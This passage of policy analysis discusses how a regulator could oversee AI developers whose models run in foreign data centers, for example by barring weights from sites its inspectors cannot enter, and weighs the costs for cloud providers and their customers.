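The EU needs an American cloud provider's consent to inspect a building in the United States, and the American government can object. An American supervisor would have a large advantage because so much frontier training takes place in the United States, but it would have the same problem abroad. OpenAI, for example, announced plans in 2025 for a large data center campus in Abu Dhabi with local partners.

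A supervisor with power over the developer doesn't need power over a foreign cloud provider. It could forbid the developer to send weights to any data center that the supervisor's inspectors, or those of a trusted ally, can't enter. The provider would then have to decide whether the business was worth the inspections. This would work well for a few large training sites. Managed model services are harder, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft want to run models close to customers in dozens of countries, and some of those governments will refuse to let foreign inspectors in. A developer could serve customers there from a neighboring country, but answers would be slower and it would lose sales to customers whose data may not leave the country.
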